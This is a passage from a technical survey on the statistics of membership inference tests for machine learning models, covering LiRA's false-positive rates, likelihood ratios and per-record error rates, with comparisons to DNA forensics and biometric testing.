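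Zhao and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most q times the share of non-members among the candidates. The proof requires the known non-members to be exchangeable with the non-members among the candidates, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint probabilities of their scores. In an experiment with LiRA on CIFAR-10, half of the candidates were non-members and q was 15%, so the theorem's limit was 7.5%. The measured FDR was 14.5%, nearly twice that limit, though the researchers describe it as close to the guarantee. One possible reason for the excess is that the known non-members' scores come from shadow models and the candidates' scores from the target model, so the two may not be exchangeable. The published FDR plots cover only pools in which half or three quarters of the candidates are members.

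When members are rarer or harder to detect, the list may be empty. Banaei and colleagues compared each candidate with 3,865 known non-members and set an FDR limit of 5%. Their main test flagged no members, even when half the pool were members. At that proportion, a version that allowed for the noise in each document's score flagged 54 of 4,832 members, along with three non-members. It flagged almost no members when they made up 5% of the pool or less. At 0.2%, even a perfect test would have flagged no documents, because the procedure would have required a p-value of 0.01% and the smallest possible was about 0.026%.

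Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, also found it easier to detect that a collection contains members than to identify them. They tested scientific papers on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with public training data. When half the papers in a collection of 100 were members, their test of the whole collection detected a difference from known non-members essentially every time. With an FDR limit of 10%, however, the list included fewer than 10% of the members, and only 11–13% when every paper was a member. For medical questions and answers that they had used to fine-tune another model (train it further on a specialized task), the list included about 75% of the members when they made up half the collection.

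A large batch can also help estimate the prior. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, use the fact that non-members' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members' p-values are mostly small. If 80 of 1,000 candidates have p-values above 0.9, and few of these are members, the batch contains about 800 non-members. Liu and colleagues estimate the share of non-members with a smoother method and multiply all the p-values by it, which lengthens the list of records identified as members. In one experiment with an FDR limit of 50%, this raised the share of members found from 52% to 86%. However, a list that may be half wrong is poor evidence. The estimate is also an average for the whole batch, so an article from a website that the developer admits to copying deserves a higher prior.

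The FDR is an average too, and the weakest record on the list can be much less likely to be a member than the rest. In the earlier bell-curve example with d = 3, suppose the prior is 10% and the tester sets the threshold so that 90% of flagged records are members. A record that just reaches the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 13, and so only a 59% probability of being a member.

### Reporting a decision or a likelihood ratio

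An expert can report a decision made at a fixed error rate or the strength of the evidence in the case at hand. For the mislabelled photograph in the previous section, the two reports would look like this:

| | Decision at a fixed FPR | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert reports | The test flagged the photograph, and it flags 0.1% of non-members | The model's confidence is 380 times as probable if the photograph was a member |
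| What the number describes | The procedure over many uses | The evidence about this photograph |
| What the expert must know | How often non-members exceed the threshold | How probable the observed score is for members and for non-members |

Neither a flag nor a likelihood ratio gives the probability of membership without a prior probability. The likelihood ratio keeps more of the evidence than a flag does, but it depends more on the fitted curves.

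Forensic scientists commonly report DNA matches as likelihood ratios. *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified* (Balding and Donnelly, 1996) defines the ratio as the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect left the sample, divided by its probability if somebody else did. In the simplest case, the suspect is certain to match if they left the sample, and an unrelated person matches with a small probability p, so the ratio is 1/p. The expert reports the ratio, and the court weighs it with the other evidence, such as an eyewitness or an alibi.

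Forensic voice comparison can use the same approach. The expert divides the probability of the measured similarities if one person spoke in both recordings by their probability if the speakers were different people. A similarity that many speakers share gives a low ratio, just as high confidence on an easy photograph is weak evidence of membership.

The prior matters less for DNA because the likelihood ratios can be enormous. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives an example in which a ratio of about a trillion and a prior of one in a million still give odds of about a million to one that the suspect is the source. The prior matters more with weaker identifiers and large populations, and membership tests are much closer to this case. At a prior of one in 10,000, a ratio of 380 gives a probability of membership below 4%.

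### Checking that the ratios are calibrated

Likelihood ratios are calibrated if they are as strong as their values imply. Forensic scientists check this with pairs of samples that they know come from the same source or from different sources. A ratio near 100 should occur about 100 times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. If a membership test is run on equal numbers of members and non-members, and 1,010 records have ratios near 100, about ten of them should be non-members. If 50 are, the ratios are too high, and the correct ratio for those records is about 19.

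The 1/t bound provides another check. No more than 1% of different-source pairs should have a ratio of 100 or more, apart from sampling error.

Speaker recognition researchers also use a single score for this purpose, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez developed in 2006. Writing LR for the reported ratio, the cost is half the sum of two averages:

- the average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs
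- the average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs

A method that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a cost of 1. Strong evidence in the wrong direction raises the cost sharply. A ratio of 380 contributes 0.004 to the first average if the match is true, but 8.6 to the second if it is false.

To find out how much of the cost comes from poor calibration, the scientists adjust the ratios to fit the known pairs as well as possible while keeping the ratios in the same order. The resulting fall in cost is the part due to poor calibration, and the remaining cost depends on how well the method separates the two kinds of pair.

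A membership tester could do the same with models whose training data is known. Very large ratios are hard to check this way, because measuring how often a ratio of a million occurs by chance takes millions of non-members. For the most extreme DNA ratios, experts rely on a model of how common each genetic variant is and how the variants occur together.

### Does searching a database weaken a match?

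When the police have no suspect, they sometimes search a DNA database and find one match. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this "cold hit" is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected.

In 1992, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended testing further parts of the DNA and presenting only those results at trial. In 1996, according to *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021), another committee recommended dividing the likelihood ratio by the number of profiles in the database. As with the FPIR, the reasoning is that a larger search is more likely to produce a chance match. In one California murder case, the probability of a chance match was one in 1.1 million and the database held 338,000 profiles. Dividing reduces the ratio from 1.1 million to about 3.3, and the defence argued that the match was no longer strong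 evidence.

Balding and Donnelly had already rejected this kind of argument. They wrote that the court is trying one person, so the chance that somebody in the database would match is irrelevant. They imagined a database of everyone on earth in which exactly one person matches. That person must be the source if the laboratory made no mistakes, yet the argument for division would make the match worthless. In their view, a search slightly strengthens the evidence because it also rules out the other people in the database. Anders Stockmarr also used likelihood ratios in 1999 but defended the opposite conclusion. Balding replied in *The DNA database search controversy* (2002) that both Stockmarr and the 1996 committee were wrong.

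*DNA database matches* (2020) explains that the two ratios are mathematically equivalent because they answer different questions and go with different priors. Suppose that 1,338,000 men could have committed the Californian murder, including the 338,000 in the database, and that all were equally likely to have done so before the search:

| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the match |
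|---|---|---|---|
| Did the matching man leave the sample? | 1 to 1,337,999 | 1.47 million | 1.1 to 1 |
| Did someone in the database leave it? | 0.338 to 1 | 3.25 | 1.1 to 1 |

The first ratio comes from a formula in *Forensic Identification* (2012), (n − 1) / (p × (n − N)), where n is the number of possible sources and N the size of the database. It is higher than 1.1 million because the search ruled out 337,999 other men. Either ratio gives a probability of about 52% that the matching man left the sample, as long as it is combined with the prior for the same question.

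Ruling out other people strengthens the case against a DNA suspect because the sample has only one source, but a developer may have used any number of a publisher's articles. Test results for the other articles may be strong evidence about the flagged one if the developer copied whole archives, but they are no evidence if it chose each article separately.

Suppose a developer trained on either all 1,000 of a publisher's articles or none, and the publisher tests every article at a TPR of 8.4% and an FPR of 0.1%. The test would flag about 84 articles if the developer trained on them and about one if it did not. If the test flags only one article, that is strong evidence that the developer did not train on the archive, provided the results are roughly independent. But a court shown only the flagged article would see evidence that multiplied the odds of membership by 84. The publisher therefore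 has to disclose how many articles it tested and how many the test flagged.

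## Can a false-positive rate of 0.1% or 0.001% be measured, and does it hold on a new model?

The previous section treated the test's false-positive rate (FPR) as known, but a tester has to measure it by counting how many known non-members the test flags. At very low rates, the test may flag none. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members for CIFAR-10, so a test should flag about 25 of them at an FPR of 0.1% and an average of 0.25 at an FPR of 0.001%.

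### How many non-members a tester needs

Biometric testers have two rules of thumb for this problem, and Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, describe both.

If a test makes no errors in N independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about 3/N. This is called the rule of three. A test with an error rate of p makes no errors in N trials with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and replaces the 3 with 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%.

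With 25,000 non-members and no false positives, the limit is 0.012%, twelve times the 0.001% that the tester wants to claim. Lowering the limit to 0.001% requires 300,000 independent non-members with no false positives.

Even 300,000 non-members will probably not be enough to confirm an FPR of at most 0.001% if the true rate is exactly 0.001%. The test would flag three of them on average and none only 5% of the time. With one false positive, the tester needs about 474,000 non-members to confirm the same limit. To have a good chance of success with 300,000, the tester needs a test whose true FPR is well below 0.001%. At a true FPR of 0.0001%, the chance of no false positives is 74%.

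The rule of 30, which George Doddington and colleagues proposed for speaker recognition, applies when a tester wants to estimate an error rate and not just put an upper bound on it. The tester needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. If an experiment produces 30 errors on average, the count varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5. About 90% of the time, the count is within 9 errors, or 30%, of the average (1.645 standard deviations).

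| | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false positives among 25,000 non-members | 25 | 0.25 |
| Non-members needed to limit the rate, if the test flags none | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Non-members needed to measure it to within 30% | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Non-members needed to measure it to within 10% | 276,000 | 27.6 million |

The last row uses Iyer's figure of 276 errors for a margin of 10%. Iyer also warns against reading the rule as "keep testing until 30 errors turn up", because the tester would not know in advance how large the test had to be.

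By these standards, 25,000 non-members are nearly enough to measure an FPR of 0.1% to within 30%, but too few to measure 0.001%. Papers still report results at 0.001% because researchers usually choose the threshold from the same scores they use to measure the FPR. They put it just above the highest-scoring non-member, so the measured FPR is zero. Another non-member from the same source has a 1 in 25,001 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so the expected FPR at that threshold is 0.004%. LiRA found 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members at a nominal FPR of 0.001%. If its real FPR was 0.004%, flagging a record multiplies the odds of membership by 550 instead of 2,200. At a prior of 0.1%, the positive predictive value (PPV) drops from 69% to about 36%.

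### Why pooled scores are not independent trials

Both rules assume that the trials are independent. Mansfield and Wayman call the rules over-optimistic because ten samples from each of 100 people give a tester less information than one sample from each of 1,000. Iyer adds that the rule of 30 has no mathematical justification when testers reuse the same enrolled people.

A membership tester can easily produce 300,000 scores by testing many records on one model or a few records on many models, but neither method gives 300,000 independent trials.

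Suppose that one training run in 50 produces an odd model on which the test flags 1% of non-members, and that the test flags none on the other models. The average false-positive rate is then 0.02%. A tester who scores 300,000 non-members on a single model has a 98% chance of picking an ordinary model and seeing no false positives. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.001%, a twentieth of the true average. Spreading the scores over ten models helps little, because there is still an 82% chance that all ten are ordinary.

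Now suppose that all models are alike, and that the test wrongly flags the same non-members on every model, one in 5,000. The average FPR is again 0.02%. A tester who scores the same 3,000 non-members on each of 100 models also has 300,000 scores, but there is a 55% chance that the 3,000 records include none that the test wrongly flags.

To find out how common odd models are, a tester has to count models. If the tester trains 256 models and none is odd, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of about 1.2% on the share of training runs that produce odd ones.

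The FPR can also differ between records, so the most relevant trials for a disputed record are models trained without it. Showing by counting that the record's FPR is no higher than 0.001% would take 300,000 such models, and 0.1% would take 3,000. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, 256 small CIFAR-10 models took about 29 hours to train on one graphics card. At that speed, 300,000 models would take nearly four years and 3,000 would take about two weeks. LiRA fits a curve instead of counting because counting requires so many models.

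Mansfield and Wayman advise testers to recruit as many people as they can before collecting more samples from each. To estimate the uncertainty, they suggest repeatedly resampling the test's own data at random, choosing people first and then attempts by those people, which preserves the dependence between each person's attempts. A membership tester could choose models first and then records, but resampling can't reveal an unusual kind of model that the tester never trained.

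### Carrying a threshold over to another model

Counting false positives addresses only the uncertainty due to chance. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, use "uncertainty" more broadly, to mean doubt about how well a test result represents the quantity that the tester says it measures. They point out that the result is usually only a proxy for what the tester wants to know. An outsider who tests a developer's model has this problem, because they can measure an FPR on shadow models but want to know the FPR on the developer's model.

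Najeeb Jebreel, Mona Khalil and two colleagues measured how far the two can differ in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. For each dataset and way of training, they trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data. Each model took a turn as the target, with the other 255 as shadow models. They set the threshold in two ways:

- on the target itself, using the true membership of its records, as most published evaluations do;
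- on the other models, by finding the threshold that gives the nominal FPR on each of the 255 and taking the median.

An outsider can use only the second method, because the first requires the answers that the test is supposed to provide.

The CIFAR-10 models were trained in three ways. The baseline followed Carlini and colleagues' recipe and reached 93.6% accuracy on new images. But it was badly overfitted in its loss, which averaged 71 times higher on new images than on training images.

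The researchers trained the second group of models with stronger measures against overfitting. They rotated the training images, changed their colours and swapped patches between them. They also switched off a random tenth of some of the network's units at each step and penalized large weights more heavily. The loss on new images was only 1.9 times the training loss, and accuracy rose slightly to 94.1%.

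The third group combined such measures with transfer learning, in which training starts from a model already trained on another dataset, here ImageNet. The loss ratio fell to 1.4 and accuracy rose to 97.0%.

When the threshold was set on the target model for a nominal FPR of 0.001%, the measured FPR was zero for all three groups and the PPV was 100% at every prior, because each CIFAR-10 model had only about 25,000 non-members, too few to measure a rate this low. The true-positive rate (TPR) fell from 4.0% for the baseline to 0.25% with the measures against overfitting, and to 0.065% when transfer learning was added.

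Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, also found that such measures weaken LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 19.6% of members when the model trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 0.73% with random cropping alone, and 0.18% with all the image alterations combined. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the model trained on unaltered images was only 77% accurate on new images.

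When Jebreel, Khalil and their colleagues set the threshold on the other models, online LiRA gave these averages on CIFAR-10. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 256 targets.

| Training | Nominal FPR | Achieved FPR | TPR | PPV at a 1% prior | PPV at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001% | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 4.0% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Against overfitting | 0.001% | 0.033% ± 0.466% | 0.22% | 67% | 91% |
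| With transfer learning too | 0.001% | 0.017% ± 0.045% | 0.08% | 49% | 71% |
| Baseline | 0.1% | 0.101% ± 0.022% | 10.2% | 51% | 92% |
| Against overfitting | 0.1% | 0.189% ± 0.871% | 2.8% | 22% | 73% |
| With transfer learning too | 0.1% | 0.112% ± 0.056% | 0.56% | 5% | 37% |

With the measures against overfitting, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, 33 times as much.

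### One odd model among 256

The standard deviation of 0.466% is 14 times the average, which suggests that the threshold did not fail evenly. For any set of numbers that can't be negative, the largest is at least the mean plus the variance divided by the mean. Here that is

0.033% + (0.466%)² / 0.033% ≈ 6.6%.

Even allowing for rounding, the test must therefore have flagged 6.5% or more of non-members on at least one of the 256 models. The rates for all 256 models add up to only about 8.4%, so the other 255 had an average FPR below 0.01%.

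Offline LiRA, which uses only shadow models trained without the record, did even worse, with an achieved FPR of 0.262% ± 4.138%. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about two thirds of non-members on one model.

The PPV of 67% is the average of the PPVs calculated for each model, so the odd model counts no more than any other, even though it produced most of the false flags in the experiment. An accuser who has one flag, on a model that may or may not be odd, should instead calculate the PPV from the average TPR and the average FPR. At a prior of 1%, this gives a PPV of only about 6%.

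An accuser with some known non-members can rule out such an extreme failure fairly easily. The test would flag about 13 of 200 non-members on a model where its FPR is 6.5%, and almost certainly none on an ordinary model. But 200 non-members are too few to distinguish an FPR of 0.001% from one of 0.1%.

The 67% is also a coarse measurement. With 25,000 non-members, a single false positive makes the FPR 0.004%. At a TPR of about 0.2% and a prior of 1%, that one false positive lowers a model's PPV from 100% to about 34%. The individual PPVs had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, probably largely because some models had no false positives and others had one or two.

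### Where the threshold held

On the overfitted baseline, the threshold carried over to a new model about as accurately as could be measured. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the achieved FPR averaged 0.101%, with a standard deviation of 0.022%. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.020%, because a count of false positives that averages 25 has a standard deviation of about 5.

At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, the baseline's achieved FPR is 0.002%. The way the threshold is set can explain this difference. Each model's own threshold has to be at or above the score of its highest-scoring non-member. If the tester uses the median of these thresholds for every model, about half the models will have at least one false positive. This corresponds to an average of about 0.7 false positives per model, or an FPR of 0.003%, even if the models don't differ at all.

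The threshold also held on some models with measures against overfitting. The achieved FPR was 0.002% ± 0.003% on CIFAR-100 and 0.001% ± 0.001% on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records. Yet the PPVs at a 1% prior were only 70% and 58%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* attributes the loss of PPV mainly to errors in the FPR combined with low priors. In these two cases, the low TPR seems to be a better explanation, since the test found only 0.30% and 0.019% of members.

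Even on CIFAR-10, a small change to LiRA avoided the problem. The results in the table come from the version that estimates a separate variance for each record. When the researchers used one variance for all records, the threshold held on the models with measures against overfitting:

| LiRA version | Nominal FPR | Achieved FPR | TPR | PPV at a 1% prior | PPV at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
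| Separate variances | 0.001% | 0.033% ± 0.466% | 0.22% | 67% | 91% |
| One variance | 0.001% | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 0.64% | 80% | 97% |
| Separate variances | 0.1% | 0.189% ± 0.871% | 2.8% | 22% | 73% |
| One variance | 0.1% | 0.103% ± 0.032% | 3.5% | 27% | 79% |

The version with one variance also found more members, nearly three times as many at 0.001%. At a nominal 0.001%, its average PPV meets the standard set in Jebreel and colleagues' review, 95% at a prior of 10%, but the version with separate variances falls short. A tester who knows only that the model may not be overfitted therefore has a good reason to use one variance, even with hundreds of shadow models. The gap also shows how much a small modelling choice matters at such low false-positive rates.

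On models trained by transfer learning to classify German traffic signs, LiRA with separate variances achieved an FPR of 0.037% and a TPR of 0.038%, so a flag was almost no evidence that a record was in the training data. No threshold would have helped much. These models were about 99% accurate on new images.

The threshold varies less at a higher nominal FPR. On the CIFAR-10 models with measures against overfitting, the typical deviation from the median threshold was 27% of the median at a nominal 0.001% and 7.5% at 0.1%. Across 12 repeats of the whole experiment, these figures rose to 40% and 12%. At a nominal 1%, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) found that a threshold averaged over ten simulated targets gave an FPR close to 1% on the real targets.

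Transfer learning gives a steadier threshold, but a flag is then weaker evidence of membership. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the achieved FPR was 0.112%. A flag multiplied the odds of membership by only about five, so at a prior of 1%, about 95% of the flagged records were non-members.

### Would the test flag the same records after retraining?

Jebreel, Khalil and their colleagues also asked whether the test finds the same members each time. They trained 12 sets of 256 CIFAR-10 models, with the same settings and measures against overfitting but different random choices. For each set, they listed every image that LiRA correctly flagged on at least one of the 128 models trained on that image.

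At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, 4,833 images appeared on at least one of the 12 lists and 367 of them appeared on all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. At 0.1%, 18,132 images appeared on at least one list and 2,748 appeared on all 12, an overlap of 15.2%. Adding runs with four kinds of change, including a different network design and transfer learning, reduced the overlap at 0.001% to 2.5%.

These percentages make the lists look less alike than they are, because an image missing from just one of the 12 lists counts against the overlap, and every new list can add images to the total. On average, two lists overlapped by about 50% and shared 954 images. Two lists of typical size, about 1,550 images, would have shared only about 48 if drawn at random from the 50,000 images. About a quarter of the images on a typical list appeared on all 12. The 2.5% is a share of all the images that appeared on at least one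 list, so it doesn't support the paper's inference that more than 97% of the images flagged in any single run failed to recur consistently.

Even images that are easy to detect can be falsely flagged, so they are not necessarily safe evidence against a developer. There were 367 images on all 12 lists, but the number fell to 90 when the researchers kept only images that LiRA never wrongly flagged within a run. The other 277 must each have had at least one false positive on the 1,536 models trained without them. If each image had an FPR of 0.001%, only about 1.5% of images would have had one.

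Rankings were more stable between runs than lists. The researchers scored each image's detectability as the gap between its median log-likelihood ratio on models trained with it and on models trained without it. The rank correlation between two runs averaged 0.835, where 1 would mean an identical order. On average, 330 of the 500 highest-ranked images in one run were also in the top 500 in another, and 134 images were in the top 500 in all 12 runs. Of the images that dropped out of the top 500, about 70% were still in the top 3%, and 90% were in the top 6%.

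Only four different images ranked first in the 12 runs. Their scores varied much more than their ranks. One of them ranked first in three runs and had a mean score of 45.8 over all 12, but its median score was 9.3.

Taking the top 2.24% of each ranking gave as many images that recur in every run as the 0.001% threshold did. There were 368 recurring images out of 2,280, an overlap of 16%. The researchers conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records for an audit than at picking out a small set from one run.

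The ranking is useful to a developer who wants to know which records need protection. It doesn't help an accuser much, because it summarizes results from 256 models whose training data the researchers knew. A high rank means that the test would probably detect the record if it was in the training data. It does not show that the record was in the disputed model's training data.

### What follows for one released model

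The retraining results show that a record's vulnerability depends on the record itself and on the initial weights, the order of the examples and the other records in the training data. A developer who protects only the records flagged in one run will therefore miss others that the next run exposes.

None of this refutes a claim about one released model. Suppose a test has an FPR of 0.1% and detects each member with a probability of 10%, independently in every training run. Across two runs with the same members, the test would flag 19% of them at least once and 1% both times, so only about 5% of the flagged members would be flagged twice. Yet in each run a flag would multiply the odds of membership by 100. Similarly, a clear fingerprint is no weaker as evidence if the same person left only a smudge on another visit.

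For the same reason, a developer can't answer an accusation by retraining the model with the record and showing that the test no longer flags it, because the accusation is about the released model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* also says that a fixed, deployed model may still carry risk despite instability across runs, although this instability limits what anyone can conclude about single records from one run.

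A test that gives different answers about the same model has a more serious problem. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt tests with different random seeds. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they built Shokri and colleagues' test three times from the same data, and at an FPR of 10% the three versions found largely different members. This disagreement comes from the tester's own shadow models and classifiers, so an accuser can't attribute it to differences between target models.

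The simple loss threshold doesn't have this problem, because the tester makes no random choices. But it can still be wrong, because a fixed threshold will flag the same easy non-member every time.

Wang and colleagues recommend combining several versions of a test, and several kinds of test. On CIFAR-10, the combination found five times as many members at an FPR of 0.1% as the best single test. An accuser who combines tests has to choose the combination rule in advance and report every result.

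## Does a low average false-positive rate hold for the record in question?

A tester usually measures the false-positive rate (FPR) as an average over thousands of known non-members. But an accusation concerns a single record, and the test may falsely flag that record much more often than average. Biometric testers have long had a similar problem, because some people cause many more false matches than others.

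### People who are easy to mistake for each other

Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, studied this problem in systems that recognize speakers by voice. They gave four kinds of speaker the names of animals:

- Sheep are the majority, for whom the system works normally.
- Goats are hard to recognize and cause many of the misses.
- Lambs have references that strangers' voices easily match.
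- Wolves have voices that easily match other people's references.

Doddington and colleagues' data included 399,462 comparisons between recordings of different women. Statistical tests showed that the scores depended on who was speaking and on whose reference the system used. They doubted that speakers fall into distinct classes and thought they more likely lie on a continuum. The quarter of speakers the system most often failed to recognize accounted for 75% of the misses.

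In the earlier comparison with biometrics, a trained model corresponds to a probe and a record to a reference. A wolf is therefore a model on which the test flags many non-members, such as the odd CIFAR-10 model in the previous section. A lamb is a record that the test flags on many models trained without it.

Identical twins are an extreme case. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, NIST, 2022) tested face matchers on photographs of 698 pairs of twins. It set each threshold to give a false match rate of 0.01% for different people of the same sex in a general collection of police photographs. Five accurate matchers declared a match in more than 99% of comparisons between identical twins. The rate was 78% to 85% for fraternal twins of the same sex and 3% to 16% for those of different sexes. A threshold high enough to tell twins apart would reject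 too many genuine users to be practical.

Twins have almost no effect on the average FMR. About 3% of babies in the US are twins or other multiples, so a city of a million people might have 15,000 pairs of twins among about 500 billion possible pairs of people. Even if every pair of twins matched falsely, they would add only 0.000003 percentage points to the FMR.

False-positive rates also vary between much larger groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. False-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. In high-quality photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa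 and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Some accurate search algorithms had no differences in false positives between groups that the researchers could detect.

Grother and colleagues criticize studies that compare groups' miss rates at the same FPR, because this gives each group its own threshold, whereas most real systems use one threshold for everybody. They also cite a US government study in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as pairing strangers at random. The choice of non-members can therefore change the measured FPR as much as the choice of matcher.

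False match rates (FMRs) still differ widely between groups in newer systems. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives results for one matcher at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. For men aged 20 to 35, the highlighted rates range from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on country of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each matcher's lowest and highest FMR among groups defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, all at one threshold. A membership tester could likewise report the false-positive rate for the worst class of records, but that rate would still be an average over the records in the class.

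### The pooled rate is a mean of per-record rates

Jälkö and colleagues apply the same reasoning to single records. Evaluations of LiRA often pool the scores of many records on many models and use one threshold, τ, for all of them. Write FPR_x(τ) for the probability that record x scores above τ on a model trained without it. Then

FPR(τ) = average over records x of FPR_x(τ).

The false-positive rate is an average over non-members and models, because it is the probability of a false positive when we choose a random non-member and then a random model trained without it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is an average in the same way.

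A pooled FPR of 0.1% could mean that every record has an FPR of 0.1%. It could also mean that the test always flags one record in 1,000, whether or not the model trained on it, and never flags the other 999 unless the model trained on them. If the disputed record is the one that the test always flags, the flag is not evidence that the model trained on it. Adding more non-members to the reference set would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not show whether the test always flags the disputed record.

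A simple loss threshold can easily produce such records, but a correctly calculated likelihood ratio can't. The 1/t bound means that a threshold of 1,000 keeps every record's own FPR at or below 0.1%. If LiRA always flags a record at that threshold, the curve it fitted for models trained without the record must be badly wrong.

A tester who can train shadow models can check for this with fairly little compute. If the test does not flag the record on any of 30 new models trained without it, the rule of three limits the record's own FPR to about 10%. This shows that the test does not always flag the record, but it is far from confirming a rate of 0.1%.

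Per-record rates differ even when the likelihood ratios are exact. Return to the bell curves in which training on a record raises its average score by d standard deviations. Let 84% of records have d = 0.5 and the other 16% have d = 3, and compare a single threshold of 20 on the likelihood ratio with a separate score threshold for each record:

| Records | FPR, one ratio threshold | TPR, one ratio threshold | FPR, separate thresholds | TPR, separate thresholds |
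|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.1% | 0.48% |
| d = 3 | 0.62% | 69% | 0.1% | 46% |
| All | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 7.8% |

With one ratio threshold for all records, nearly all the false positives fall on the more exposed records, whose FPR is six times the average. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, using a single threshold finds the most members for a given average FPR. A flag on an exposed record is still good evidence, since it multiplies the odds of membership by about 111. But an expert who told a court that the test had a 0.1% chance of falsely flagging that record would understate the chance by a factor of six.

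### Giving every record the same false-positive rate

Jälkö and colleagues' correction is to standardize each record's score before pooling:

z = ± (S − μ_out) / σ_out.

Here S is the model's score on the record, such as the logit of its confidence, and μ_out and σ_out are the mean and standard deviation of that score across models trained without the record. The sign is plus if training on the record raises the score on average and minus if it lowers it. If the scores are normally distributed, z follows N(0,1) for every non-member, so a threshold of 3.09 gives each record an FPR of 0.1%. Offline LiRA already standardizes scores this way, and the correction needs no extra shadow models.

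The researchers tested the correction on two kinds of model. The first was TabPFN, a model for tabular data that takes the training rows as part of its input. They used it to predict people's incomes from Adult, a census dataset. The others were CIFAR-10 classifiers that they adapted from a network already trained on a larger image collection. On Adult, false-positive rates varied widely between records under ordinary pooling, and standardizing brought them close to the target.

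Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 models to estimate each record's own TPR at an FPR of 1%, and averaged the results to get a benchmark. Ordinary pooling gave a higher TPR than the benchmark in all their settings, while the standardized scores gave one close to the benchmark, even with 64 models. They describe ordinary pooling as overestimating vulnerability. That is true if the aim is to find the average TPR when every record has the same FPR, but the higher figure can be correct for counting how many members are found using a single threshold, as the 11.1% in the table above is.

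This comparison used an FPR of 1%. Checking 0.1% would take many more models, because if half of the 4,096 models omit a given record, its score should exceed the 0.1% threshold in only about two of that half. The correction also depends on assuming the right tail shape, so records with different tails would still have different false-positive rates after standardizing.

### Why a small pool of data exaggerates vulnerability

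Standardizing also requires the right spread, which looks too small if the tester draws all the training sets from one fixed pool, as explained earlier. Jälkö and colleagues divide the observed variance into two parts:

observed variance = f × σ²_pop + σ²_rem, where f = 1 − N/N₊.

N is the size of each training set and N₊ is the size of the pool. The first part, σ²_pop, comes from the choice of training records, and only this part shrinks when the pool is small. The rest, σ²_rem, comes from other sources, such as random initial weights.

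The simple correction divides the whole observed variance by f. The more careful correction measures the variance at two pool sizes and solves for its two parts, σ²_pop and σ²_rem. For example, if the variance is 0.94 when f is 0.9 and 0.70 when f is 0.5, then σ²_pop is 0.6 and σ²_rem is 0.4, so the true variance is 1. At f = 0.5, the simple correction gives 1.4 instead. If training on the record raises its average score by 1, the true AUC is 0.76. At f = 0.5, the uncorrected variance gives an AUC of 0.80 and the simple correction gives 0.72.

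Jälkö and colleagues found this pattern on Adult. They kept the training set size fixed and varied the pool size so that each set contained between 10% and 90% of the pool. They then compared the AUCs of 100 records with those from models whose training data came from the whole population dataset. The larger the share of the pool in each training set, the more the uncorrected AUC overstated vulnerability. The simple correction tended to overcorrect at large shares, while the careful one generally stayed closer to the population AUCs. Both corrections worked well on PatchCamelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue.

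Checking the test on other models from the same pool doesn't reveal the problem, because their scores have the same narrow spread. Jälkö and colleagues therefore rescale the target models' scores too. This requires knowing which records were members, so it can improve an evaluation but can't be part of a real test.

### Records that are far more exposed than the average

An average can also hide records that a test detects nearly every time. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each image, about 10,000 models were trained without it, which was enough to set a separate threshold for that image at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

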